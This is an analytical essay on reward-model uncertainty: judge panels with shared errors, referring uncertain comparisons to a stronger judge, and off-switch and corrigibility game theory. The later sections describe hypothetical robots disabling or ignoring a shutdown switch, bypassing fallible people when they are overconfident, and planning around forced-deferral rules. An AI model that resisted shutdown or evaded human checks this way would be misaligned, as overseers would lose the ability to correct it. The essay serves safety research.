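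A guarantee requires that, but an anchor can improve training with much less. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, giving the evaluator the true answer in 1% of prompts prevented the late collapse. But both cases involve mathematics with known answers. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models as anchors on open-ended prompts, the models' scores had a correlation of −0.21, so a developer would have had little basis for trusting either one.

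Assumptions about how the errors arise can take the place of an anchor. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate quality from shared biases using only the judges' scores:

1. Compute the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which shows how each pair of judges is related once the other judges' scores are taken into account.
2. Split it into a part that describes direct links between a few judges and a part that describes hidden factors affecting many of them.
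3. Treat the factor behind the strongest shared variation as quality, and weight the judges by how strongly they respond to it.

Across 12 benchmarks, CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores. It relies on the assumption that quality is the strongest influence the judges share, which is least likely after heavy optimisation. If a policy's answers are all about equally good but vary a lot in length, the strongest shared influence may be a preference for length. A small set of human ratings can replace the assumption, but those ratings again come from outside the judges. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, CARE chose 11 correct solutions, one fewer than the plain mean did.

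The supporting theorem for numerical scores also requires the judges' responses to different factors to be orthogonal. In the simplest case, quality raises every judge's score equally, and the private errors are unrelated and have the same variance. Any other factor must then raise some judges' scores and lower others' by the same total, so the plain mean would already cancel it. A bias that raises every score equally, like c, violates orthogonality and can't be separated from quality. A version of the theorem for discrete judgments doesn't require orthogonality, but it needs three groups of judges whose scores are unrelated once quality and the shared bias are known.

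Gorbett and colleagues look for contradictions instead. They present a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Exactly one is true, so two models that accept both must share an error, and no labels are needed to detect it. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. It also needs claims with clear opposites. When judges compare two poems, one could swap the order and check whether their preferences change, but judges who all overrate length would pass that test.

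The same researchers also trained a classifier to detect errors from the models' internal activity, using claims that both models had accepted and that were labelled true or false. Given one false and one true claim from the same dataset, the classifier ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time. On datasets it hadn't seen in training, this fell to between 64% and 66%, where chance is 50%. The method requires access to the judges' weights as well as labelled examples, and a policy in training would keep producing responses unlike those examples.

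## Asking a person or a stronger judge when the reward model is unsure

A system can also use the reward model's uncertainty estimates to decide which comparisons to refer to a person or to a stronger, more expensive model. The reward model judges the rest. Referral adds outside information that a panel of similar judges lacks, but only for the comparisons that the uncertainty estimate flags.

Asking a person or a stronger judge when the reward model is unsure is the closest that reward models come to deference in practice. A simple test of this method is whether it gives better results than asking equally often at random.

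### Choosing which clips people compare

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used disagreement between reward models to choose what to ask people while training simulated robots and Atari players. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better behaviour. An ensemble of three reward models learned from their choices. The system sampled ten times as many pairs as it needed and asked about those on which the three models' predictions varied most.

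*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) writes this measure as p(1 − p), where p is the share of members that favour the first clip. With three members, it is 0 if they all agree and 2/9 if one disagrees, so it sorts the pairs into only two groups.

Christiano and colleagues tested using disagreement to choose questions in eight robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Gleave and Irving report that this saved data in three quarters of them, which would be about 11 of the 15. In some tasks it did worse than choosing questions at random, and Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation to the ideal way of choosing them.

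Asking questions throughout training also mattered. When all of them came at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies went on indefinitely.

### Avoiding near-duplicate questions

On text, Gleave and Irving (2022) found no benefit from disagreement. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) used the same human comparisons of summaries, and plain disagreement again did no better than random choice on Reddit posts, even with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

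They attribute this partly to redundant label requests. Their system requested 320 labels at a time, from a pool of about 92,000 pairs of summaries that covered only about 14,000 different posts. If the ensemble disagreed about one pair of summaries of a post, it probably disagreed about other pairs for that post too. One label might have resolved the disagreement about all of them, but the system couldn't update its estimates until it retrained. In a batch chosen by disagreement, only about 70% of the posts were distinct.

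Melo and colleagues therefore added a second term:

value of asking = disagreement + β · novelty of the post

Disagreement here is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions. Like the variance of those predictions, it is zero when all the members agree. A post is novel if few other posts resemble it and the training set contains few of its neighbours. The system updates novelty after every pick, so it doesn't choose the same post repeatedly within a batch.

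With this term, the reward model needed 33% fewer labels than with random selection to perform equally well on Reddit summaries, for example 8,000 instead of 12,000. On news summaries, which tested how well the Reddit labels carried over to unfamiliar material, it needed 68% fewer.

Novelty alone did worse than novelty and disagreement together, so disagreement contributed to these savings. Replacing disagreement with total uncertainty, which includes label noise, also did much worse. This is better evidence for ensembles than the 2022 result, but it concerns which labels are useful for training, and a pair can be useful for training even if the reward model already gets it right.

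### What 200 referrals can catch

In the simplest kind of referral, the answer from the person or stronger judge only replaces the reward model's output for one comparison, so an error that the uncertainty estimate misses remains uncorrected. If the answer is added to the reward model's training data, it can correct many later scores.

Suppose a reward model makes 200 errors in 1,000 comparisons, and the budget allows 200 referrals. Random referrals would include 40 of the errors on average. An uncertainty signal that picked out 90 would more than double that, but 110 errors would remain among the 800 comparisons that nobody checks, so nearly 14% of the verdicts the system accepted as safe would be wrong.

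The judge makes mistakes too. If it is wrong on 10% of the comparisons it receives, the total after referral is 130 errors with the better signal and 180 with random choice. The better signal still results in 50 fewer errors than random choice, but most of the original 200 remain.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a reasoning model

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a preference model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 human comparisons. When this model's uncertainty about a pair of responses is high, the much larger DeepSeek-R1 reasons about the pair and judges which is better.

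The uncertainty comes from a single model. Its last layer turns the network's representation of a pair, h, into D = 4,096 features using random numbers W and b that stay fixed:

φ = √(2/D) · cos(Wh + b)

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

Σ is the covariance of the layer's weights, which the researchers compute from the training pairs much as in the Laplace approximation, and λ is a scaling factor. The cosines make the layer behave approximately like a Gaussian process, so it can flag the kind of overlong response that a linear head misses, if the network's representation of the response also looks unfamiliar.

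The model divides its predicted score difference by its uncertainty, u, so greater uncertainty pulls the prediction towards 50%. With u = 1.4, for example, an 80% prediction becomes 73%. If u exceeds a threshold, the judge decides instead. Xu and colleagues ignore how close the prediction is to 50% when choosing which pairs to refer, because a judge can't help much with a pair on which people would be split anyway.

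They compared this rule with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs, on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark built to expose biases towards an attractive style.

| Test set | Share referred | Accuracy, random referral | Accuracy, uncertain pairs referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 87.5% | 89.2% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 88.2% | 90.6% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 89.1% | 91.6% |
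| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 70.0% | 71.6% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 73.5% | 76.6% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 77.1% | 81.9% |

Referring every pair to the judge raised accuracy from 87.3% to 92.3% on RewardBench and from 68.0% to 88.1% on RM-Bench. Referring only the most uncertain 24% of pairs on RewardBench gave 66% of that improvement, and referring the most uncertain 27% on RM-Bench gave 43%. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, but referring the uncertain pairs still gave better accuracy for the same running time.

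This is a clear pass despite a weak signal. The p-values Xu and colleagues report imply a rank correlation of only about 0.2 between uncertainty and being wrong, similar to that of Formenti and colleagues' five-member ensemble. A correlation this weak is a poor basis for trusting individual scores, but it can still improve the choice of which ones to check.

Some of the gain may come from the uncertainty estimate picking out mathematics and coding pairs. On RM-Bench, the preference model alone was right on 59.5% of mathematics pairs and 54.2% of coding pairs, while the judge was right on 95.7% and 87.8%. A rule that sent all mathematics and code to the judge might do well too, but Xu and colleagues compared their rule only with random referral. They also didn't try referring the predictions closest to 50%, although closeness to 50% was the better guide to errors in Formenti and colleagues'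 experiment.

Errors due to style were harder to remove. On the hard part of RM-Bench, the preference model alone was wrong 55% of the time and the judge alone 21%. The combined system was still wrong 35% of the time on that part after referring 44% of the whole benchmark to the judge.

### A smaller effect on the trained policy

Xu and colleagues then used the system to train a policy, also based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policy wrote four responses to each of about 19,500 prompts, and each response's reward was its average lead over the other three. When the judge compared two responses, the one it preferred got a lead of two points, and a tie counted as zero.

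Three benchmarks, all graded by language models, measured the result. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval report how often the policy's answer beats a reference answer, and the AlpacaEval figure here is corrected for length. MT-Bench grades answers from 1 to 10.

| Pairs referred in training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| 6.4%, at random | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
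| 6.6%, most uncertain | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| 17.5%, at random | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |
| 18.3%, most uncertain | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |

Referring uncertain pairs scored higher than referring random pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval at both budgets. But the differences are small, and on Arena-Hard the confidence intervals, about two points either way, overlap. On MT-Bench, random referral scored slightly higher at the lower budget. The evidence that choosing pairs by uncertainty helps is therefore much weaker for the trained policy than for the benchmarks.

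At a threshold of 1.30, the system referred 42% to 44% of the benchmark pairs but only 9% of the pairs of policy responses in training. The training prompts were mostly general requests, so the preference model may have been right more often. But responses that look familiar and score too highly would also stay below the threshold, and the experiment doesn't measure how often that happened.

### Checking the cases that the system kept

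Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use an ensemble to decide which prompts need an outside label. For each prompt, the policy writes 20 responses, and each of 20 heads on a shared network votes for the one it scores highest. If pⱼ is the share of votes for response j,

disagreement = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

This is 0 when the vote is unanimous and 0.69 when it splits evenly between two responses. In each batch, the system looks for the cut-off that best separates high from low disagreement. Prompts above the cut-off go to an "oracle", an 8-billion-parameter reward model that stands in for people. For the others, the ensemble labels the pair of responses it is most confident about. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the oracle's, so that it doesn't learn from its own wrong labels.

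In three runs with a 1-billion-parameter policy, AERO also had a higher average win rate than referring the same average share of prompts at random, at every number of oracle queries. Its advantage should therefore come from which prompts it referred.

Singhal and colleagues also checked the labels that the ensemble had supplied itself, which most studies of referral don't do. In a separate run, they asked the oracle about all 6,381 of these pairs after an initial training period. The ensemble's labels matched the oracle's on 76.4% of the pairs and were wrong on the other 1,505. The ensemble had labelled the pairs it was most confident about, from prompts on which its members mostly agreed, and a filter had already removed near-ties. The researchers don't give the agreement rate for the referred pairs, so the audit can't show how well disagreement separated right from wrong labels.

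The cut-off also produced an inefficient number of referrals. In a single run that referred only 15% of prompts, the policy finished with a win rate of 66.2% after about 10,400 queries. The standard version referred about 46% before filtering and finished between 63.8% and 64.6% after about 27,000 queries. The same oracle supplied the labels and judged the win rates, so the win rates would not reveal the oracle's errors. People would also give noisier answers, because the oracle always gives the same verdict on the same pair.

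### Declining to answer factual questions

Language models can also respond to uncertainty by declining to answer, and current models differ greatly in how often they decline. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests this with difficult factual questions and does not penalize refusals. Its hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In September 2026 the rate was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. It is 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

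A model can have a low rate without knowing much or tracking its errors well. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has a rate of 8%. Random declining can also lower the rate. Suppose a model could answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If it always answers, its rate is 100%. If it declines half at random, it gets about 30 right and 20 wrong, and its rate falls to 29%. Showing that a model declines where it would have been wrong also requires knowing how many correct answers it gave up.

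The spread suggests that abstention depends on how developers build and train a model as well as on its knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's rate was down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead on its overall index to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy.

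All of this concerns factual recall, where a developer can check whether a model knows a date and train it to decline when it doesn't. Questions about what people want often have no known answer to check against, so a model that reliably declines to guess dates it doesn't know could still be confidently wrong about which of two responses someone would prefer.

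## The off-switch game played with measured uncertainty

Referral systems ask a person when uncertainty passes a threshold their designers chose. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a system would ask because asking serves its own objective. They showed that a system has a reason to ask if it is trying to do what a person wants, is unsure what that is, and expects the person to choose well.

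### Three options and the value of waiting

A robot, which can stand for any AI system, is considering one action. The action is worth U to a person, who knows U. The robot doesn't, but it wants the person's payoff to be as high as possible. It can:

- act at once, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- wait, which means telling the person its plan and letting the person either allow the action (U) or switch the robot off (0).

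Acting at once covers every way of bypassing the person, including disabling the switch.

Suppose the person is rational, meaning that they allow the action exactly when U is above zero. If the action is good, waiting and acting lead to the same result. If it is bad, waiting avoids the loss. Suppose also that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ, above zero, and standard deviation σ. Waiting then yields the average of max(U, 0), which is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability of falling below a given value. Acting yields μ on average. Subtracting gives

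value of waiting = σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ)

If the person is rational and asking carries no penalty, the robot does better by waiting whenever its uncertainty, σ, is above zero. This holds even if the robot is 99.9% sure its action is good, and however badly it has measured its uncertainty. The size of σ matters only when asking carries a penalty or the person makes mistakes.

The game's inventors point out its limits. The person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that the robot acts on its beliefs. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may not calculate anything like σ, so the results apply most directly to a system that consults a reward model and its uncertainty before acting.

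### A panel that is too sure

Suppose the robot takes its σ from the panel of five judges with correlated errors. The judges' scores typically spread by 0.4, while their mean is typically off by 0.93. The planned action scores 1, and asking lowers the payoff by 0.02.

With σ = 0.4, the value of waiting is

0.4 × φ(2.5) − Φ(−2.5) = 0.0070 − 0.0062 = 0.0008

which is less than the cost, so the robot acts. With the actual error (0.934 before rounding), the value is 0.210 − 0.142 = 0.068, more than three times the cost, so it should have waited. The chance that the action is harmful is about 14%, whereas the panel's spread implies 0.6%. The decision changes at a σ of about 0.67.

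The off-switch game sets the value of being switched off to zero, but a reward model's scores have no zero point. One would have to score the alternative to acting as well, for example a refusal, and use the difference between the two scores. The relevant σ is then the uncertainty about that difference, so an error that affects both scores equally cancels out.

The calculation also centres the robot's belief on the score of 1, which is correct only under a flat prior, where every value of the action is equally likely before the score arrives. If actions' values are instead normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 1 with the actual error implies a value of about 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and waiting is worth 0.085. Using the panel's spread instead of the actual error, waiting is worth 0.0013. The robot still acts when it should wait, so the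 flat prior makes little difference in this case, though it makes a large difference once a policy has searched for high scores.

### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, and who allows an action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

A larger β means a less reliable person. If μ is above zero, the value of waiting becomes

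σ² × (average slope of π) − μ × (probability that the person switches the robot off)

The first term is the benefit of the person's choice depending on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the switch were pressed at random. At σ = 0 only the loss remains, so a robot that is certain never waits for a fallible person. Sometimes that is right. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

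Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumptions about the shape of the robot's belief and of the person's mistakes. In their model the person picks the worse option with some probability, which can differ between good and bad actions. Five numbers then settle the robot's choice: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case. Their proof implies that

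value of waiting = r₋L − (1 − r₊)G

L is the probability that the action is bad times the average loss if it is, and G is the probability that it is good times the average gain. The person decides correctly about a bad action with probability r₋ and about a good action with probability r₊.

If the person errs equally often on both, and asking has no downside of its own, waiting is worthwhile when their error rate is below L / (L + G). In the panel example, L is 0.0008 and G is 1.0008, so the robot would bypass anyone who errs more than about once in 1,250 decisions. With the actual error, L is 0.068 and G is 1.068, so the robot should consult anyone who errs less than 6% of the time. Underestimating σ therefore makes the robot far too quick to bypass people who make mistakes.

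In the formula, r₋ falls when bad actions are harder to recognise, and this lowers the value of waiting however accurate the robot's uncertainty is. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a person who is perfectly rational but lacks information that the robot has. Even when both play optimally, the robot sometimes avoids shutdown. Letting the two communicate a limited amount can make the robot defer less, although communication never lowers their expected payoff.

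### Learning the person's preferences first

In these versions the robot simply has a belief about U. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot learns that belief from comparisons, as a reward model does. The person first sends a message consisting of choices between pairs of options. The robot fits a Gaussian process to those choices and then decides whether to carry out a new option, keep the status quo, or defer.

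Their person compares options with some random noise. If the status quo has a known value of zero and the noise in a comparison has standard deviation η, their formula for deferring reduces to

value of waiting = (σ²/t) φ(μ/t) − μΦ(−μ/t), where t = √(σ² + η²)

When η = 0, this is the formula for a rational person. The table applies it to the panel example, before subtracting the cost of asking.

| Noise in the person's comparison | Chance of allowing an action worth 1 | Value of waiting, σ = 0.4 | Value of waiting, σ = 0.93 |
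|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.0008 | 0.068 |
| 0.5 | 98% | −0.030 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 84% | −0.138 | −0.038 |

In the middle row, the robot that relies on the panel's spread would not wait for the person even if asking had no penalty, which would be a mistake. In the last row, the person is unreliable enough that acting without waiting is better on average, even with the correct σ.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers should not use networks that output only a point estimate of people's preferences, because a robot without uncertainty never defers to a fallible person. If sending messages carries a penalty, the robot doesn't defer to a rational person either.

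The way developers collect preferences may add to the problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a longer paper by the same researchers, considers annotators who must pick one of two answers that they find incomparable. They may choose differently on different days, and a robot that assumes everyone can rank every pair will treat this as irrationality. That moves the robot down a row in the table. A person who could have judged the planned action well may lose the chance to do so because they once had to choose between answers they couldn't compare.

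### Selection makes waiting look pointless

The action in the example had an ordinary score. An optimised policy proposes actions because they score well, and the value of waiting falls as the score rises. It falls further if training also penalises reported uncertainty, since the policy then favours actions about which σ is low. Here are two invented actions, with a penalty equal to σ:

| Action | True value | Score | Reported σ | Score minus σ | Value of waiting |
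|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| Overrated | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | almost 0 |

Training favours the overrated action. With a penalty of 0.02 for asking, the robot would ask before taking the sound action but take the harmful one without asking.

Some selection happens even without a search, because the robot takes only actions that score above zero. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a simple case. Suppose a change is truly worth −1 and measurement errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The change appears worthwhile only 16% of the time, but when it does, the measurement overstates its value by 1.53 on average.

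With a search over K candidates, the same paper gives the average overrating of the winner as

(share of score variance due to error) × (standard deviation of scores) × (average maximum of K standard normal draws)

For 32 candidates, 0.47 × 1.37 × 2.07 reproduces the panel's average overrating of about 1.3 points.

Now suppose most of the things the robot could do are harmful, with an average value of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 32 candidates by the panel's score has an average score of 1.83 and a true value of 0.51. The robot could form its belief about such an action in several ways:

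| Belief | Mean | σ | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at face value, panel's spread | 1.83 | 0.40 | almost 0 |
| Score at face value, actual error | 1.83 | 0.93 | 0.009 |
| Score corrected for selection, actual error | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.089 |

When waiting lowers the payoff by 0.02, only the robot with the corrected belief waits. A robot with a correct estimate of the panel's typical error but a flat prior doesn't wait, because the mean of its belief is still too high. Correcting the belief means pulling the score towards the value of the average action, which requires a rough estimate of that value.

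Companies that run many online experiments have the same problem when they pick the winner and then report its measured effect. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta also correct for it by pulling estimates towards a prior in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025). They warn that the result is sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so after selection. A robot in a new setting would have little basis for choosing a prior. If it assumed that typical actions are mildly useful when most are harmful, it would correct too little.

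Afrin and Shihab's limit on overrating extends to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the errors stay within the same bounds given everything the search has already tried. They caution that this condition can fail when a policy trains against the panel. A search that has found a phrase the judges overrate will keep using it, so the next error is no longer an independent draw centered on zero.

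### A robot whose reward model is wrong

Choosing the option with the highest predicted reward is most harmful when the reward model has the wrong form. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate, stable and calibrated on past data, but predicts a large benefit for its top-ranked option when that option yields none. Testing the model on separate data from the same source does not reveal this error, because the top-ranked option is unlike most of the data.

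In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) put an error of this kind into a game with a shutdown button. A risky path is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. The path is therefore worth either 2 or −50, while a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky path's value as 2 + 52θ.

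The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ and still aims to do what the person values. But it calculates that the risky path is worth either 2 or 54, both better than the safe path or being switched off, so it ignores the person's order to shut down. A loss of 50 in 5% of cases lowers the average by 2.5, and no other outcome is worth more than 2, so the person's expected value is below zero whatever orders they give.

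The faulty robot's belief about the action's value has a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 26. Despite this large uncertainty, waiting has no value for the robot, because its belief puts no probability below zero. The normal formula would have given a value of about 2, since a normal distribution always allows some chance of harm. Waiting has value only if the belief includes the possibility that the action is bad, and a wrong reward model can exclude that possibility however wide the belief is.

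Carey explains that the earlier theorems don't apply here because they assume the robot has the correct belief given what it has seen. To avoid errors in that belief by being uncertain about everything that might matter, the robot would have to reason over all possible values and worlds, which is intractable.

Reward models are more likely to have a missing feature than a flipped sign. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated a missing feature in a repeated game. The person gives orders, usually the best ones, and the robot infers from them how much weight the person puts on each feature of an action. It then does whatever is best by its estimate, which may not be what the person ordered. A robot with the right features does better than one that always obeys, because it can correct some of the person's mistakes. Its obedience declines as it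 learns, until it follows only the orders that are actually best.

Leaving features out made the robot less obedient than it should have been, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. The researchers therefore recommend giving the robot more features than it seems to need. For a reward model, the equivalent advice is to prefer a flexible form over a simple one, since a more flexible model remains uncertain about more things.

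They also found a way for a robot to detect missing features. Suppose a robot describes driving only by speed, and assumes that its value rises or falls steadily with speed. Medium speed can then never be best. If the person orders medium speed, no weight on speed explains the order, so the description must be missing something. With enough features, a robot that fits its weights to a single order should nearly always agree with that order. The proposed robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often this holds. If agreement is too rare, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one that relied on incomplete features, and did no worse when the features were complete.

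A similar check for reward models looks for human choices that the model can't fit. It needs choices about actions like the ones the robot will later propose, and it can miss errors in how the robot represents those actions. In Carey's counterexample, the robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always orders the good one, so the robot predicts the orders perfectly and passes the check, but afterwards it always carries out the bad one. A reward model that represents a careful answer and a glib one in nearly the same way would have the same problem.

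### Correcting σ from past errors

If a panel's spread is consistently too small, the obvious fix is to multiply it by a constant. In the example, the right factor is 0.93/0.4, or about 2.3, and any factor above 1.7 would have made the robot wait. Learning the factor requires cases where an outside source provides the true value, because disagreement within the panel doesn't reveal errors its members share. If the errors are normally distributed and the source is reliable, 200 cases are enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about 5%.

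The repair works as long as the ratio of error to spread is stable. For J judges whose errors are equally large and have correlation ρ, the ratio is

factor = √( (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / (J(1 − ρ)) )

For five judges, the factor is 0.45 if their errors are independent, 0.92 if the errors have a correlation of 0.39, and 2.3 if the correlation is 0.84. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured such correlations in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* for several panels choosing the better of two responses. For a frontier panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56 on RewardBench and 0.60 on a safety dataset. For a panel of ten judges built from small open-weight models, it was 0.18 and 0.27. If errors in scores were as correlated as these errors in choices, the factor would be 1.27 and 1.35 for the frontier panel, and 0.57 and 0.69 for the ten-judge panel.

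So a factor learned on one dataset would have worked tolerably well on the other, while a factor taken from another panel would have been off by about half. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate shared errors. They also found a case where a correction based on correlation would go in the wrong direction. When a vulnerable group within the panel fails together, the average correlation can fall even as the majority's decisions become less reliable, so the calculated factor would shrink even though it should grow.

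Neither dataset came from a policy trained against the judges. Suppose training with a penalty on disagreement halves the spread from 0.4 to 0.2 but leaves the error unchanged. The factor of 2.3 then gives a σ of 0.47, and waiting appears to be worth only 0.003, so the robot acts. Relearning the factor on the new policy's actions would help, but the developer would have to repeat this throughout training. And if the policy has found actions that every judge overrates by about the same amount, the mean is wrong as well as the spread, and scaling σ can't correct the mean.

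### Making the robot wait by rule

A fixed minimum for σ is simpler and doesn't depend on the spread. With a minimum of 0.7, the robot would ask about the action that scored 1. It would still take an action that scored 2 without asking, because σ would have to be about 1.16 for it to ask. This matters because optimisation produces high scores. Designers could raise the minimum, but the robot would then ask more questions about harmless actions.

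Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated how a robot's uncertainty, σ, affects the value it creates. The robot created the most value when its σ matched the correct belief. Raising σ further strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and this loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Designers can also tell the robot to wait whenever a novelty detector flags an input, but this rule wouldn't stop an overrated action that looks ordinary either.

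A floor or a novelty rule may well be good engineering, but it changes why the robot defers. In the off-switch game the robot waits because it estimates that waiting is better, whereas here it waits because the designers know that its estimate is unreliable. In the panel example, the robot calculates that waiting gains 0.0008 and loses 0.02, a net loss of 0.0192 for every forced wait. A system that could plan around the rule would therefore have a small reason to do so.

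In Carey's examples, hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown button restored a positive average payoff of 0.9, but only until the robot had a route that avoided the button. Rewarding it for shutting down made correctly working robots shut down too. Giving it exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing worked only if avoiding the button slightly reduced its reward, and failed if avoiding the button slightly increased it. Carey argues for a small shutdown module whose code people can verify and which works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. Carey also argues for designing the system to have some reason to keep the module.

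Later proposals also make shutdown independent of the robot's estimate of what people want. Benavoli and colleagues, in the longer paper, give shutdown instructions absolute priority over the task, so that no gain from continuing can outweigh them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to alter any goal so that the system accepts changes to it, and notes that the off-switch result instead requires a system that is already trying to do what a person wants. If these designs work, the off switch remains available even when the robot's uncertainty doesn't track its errors, though uncertainty that did track them would still help the robot decide when to ask.

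### How rough the signal can be

There is a good case that this demands too much of the uncertainty estimate. Deferring is a yes-or-no decision, so a poor estimate can still fall on the right side of the threshold. In the panel example, the robot waits correctly even if its σ is 28% too low. If the penalty for asking were below 0.0008, the panel's own spread would be a good enough estimate, although it is less than half the actual error. Similarly, in the referral experiments, an uncertainty signal only weakly related to error was still better than chance for selecting comparisons to check.

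Benavoli and colleagues' simulation of their signalling game also supports this view. In 1,000 runs, the robot received 30 noisy preferences and had to act, do nothing or defer. A robot with only a point estimate never deferred. Robots that used three approximations of the correct belief, from a Laplace approximation that takes little computation to a sampling method that takes much more, made broadly similar decisions. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that being roughly Bayesian is much better than ignoring uncertainty.

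This shows that the robot can take shortcuts in computing its belief. It is weaker evidence about a belief built on wrong assumptions, because the game assumes that the person's and the robot's prior is common knowledge, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely in practice. A reward model that has learned to favour confident answers has faulty assumptions, and a more exact calculation would reproduce the fault.

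The argument for a rough signal also assumes that people are reliable. With the moderately noisy person in the table, the robot waits only if σ is at least 0.75, even when waiting carries no penalty. The panel's σ is 0.4, so the robot would not wait.

An uncertainty estimate that is right on average but doesn't distinguish reliable scores from unreliable ones works well for modest scores and badly for high ones. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.2 on half of the robot's actions and 1.3 on the other half, and the robot uses 0.93, about the right overall figure, for all of them. If the person is rational and asking reduces the payoff by 0.02, the robot asks about every action that scores 1. Half of those questions are unnecessary, but the loss from each is small. The robot never asks about actions that score 2, because it calculates that waiting is worth only 0.005, although waiting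 would be worth 0.035 on the half with the larger error.
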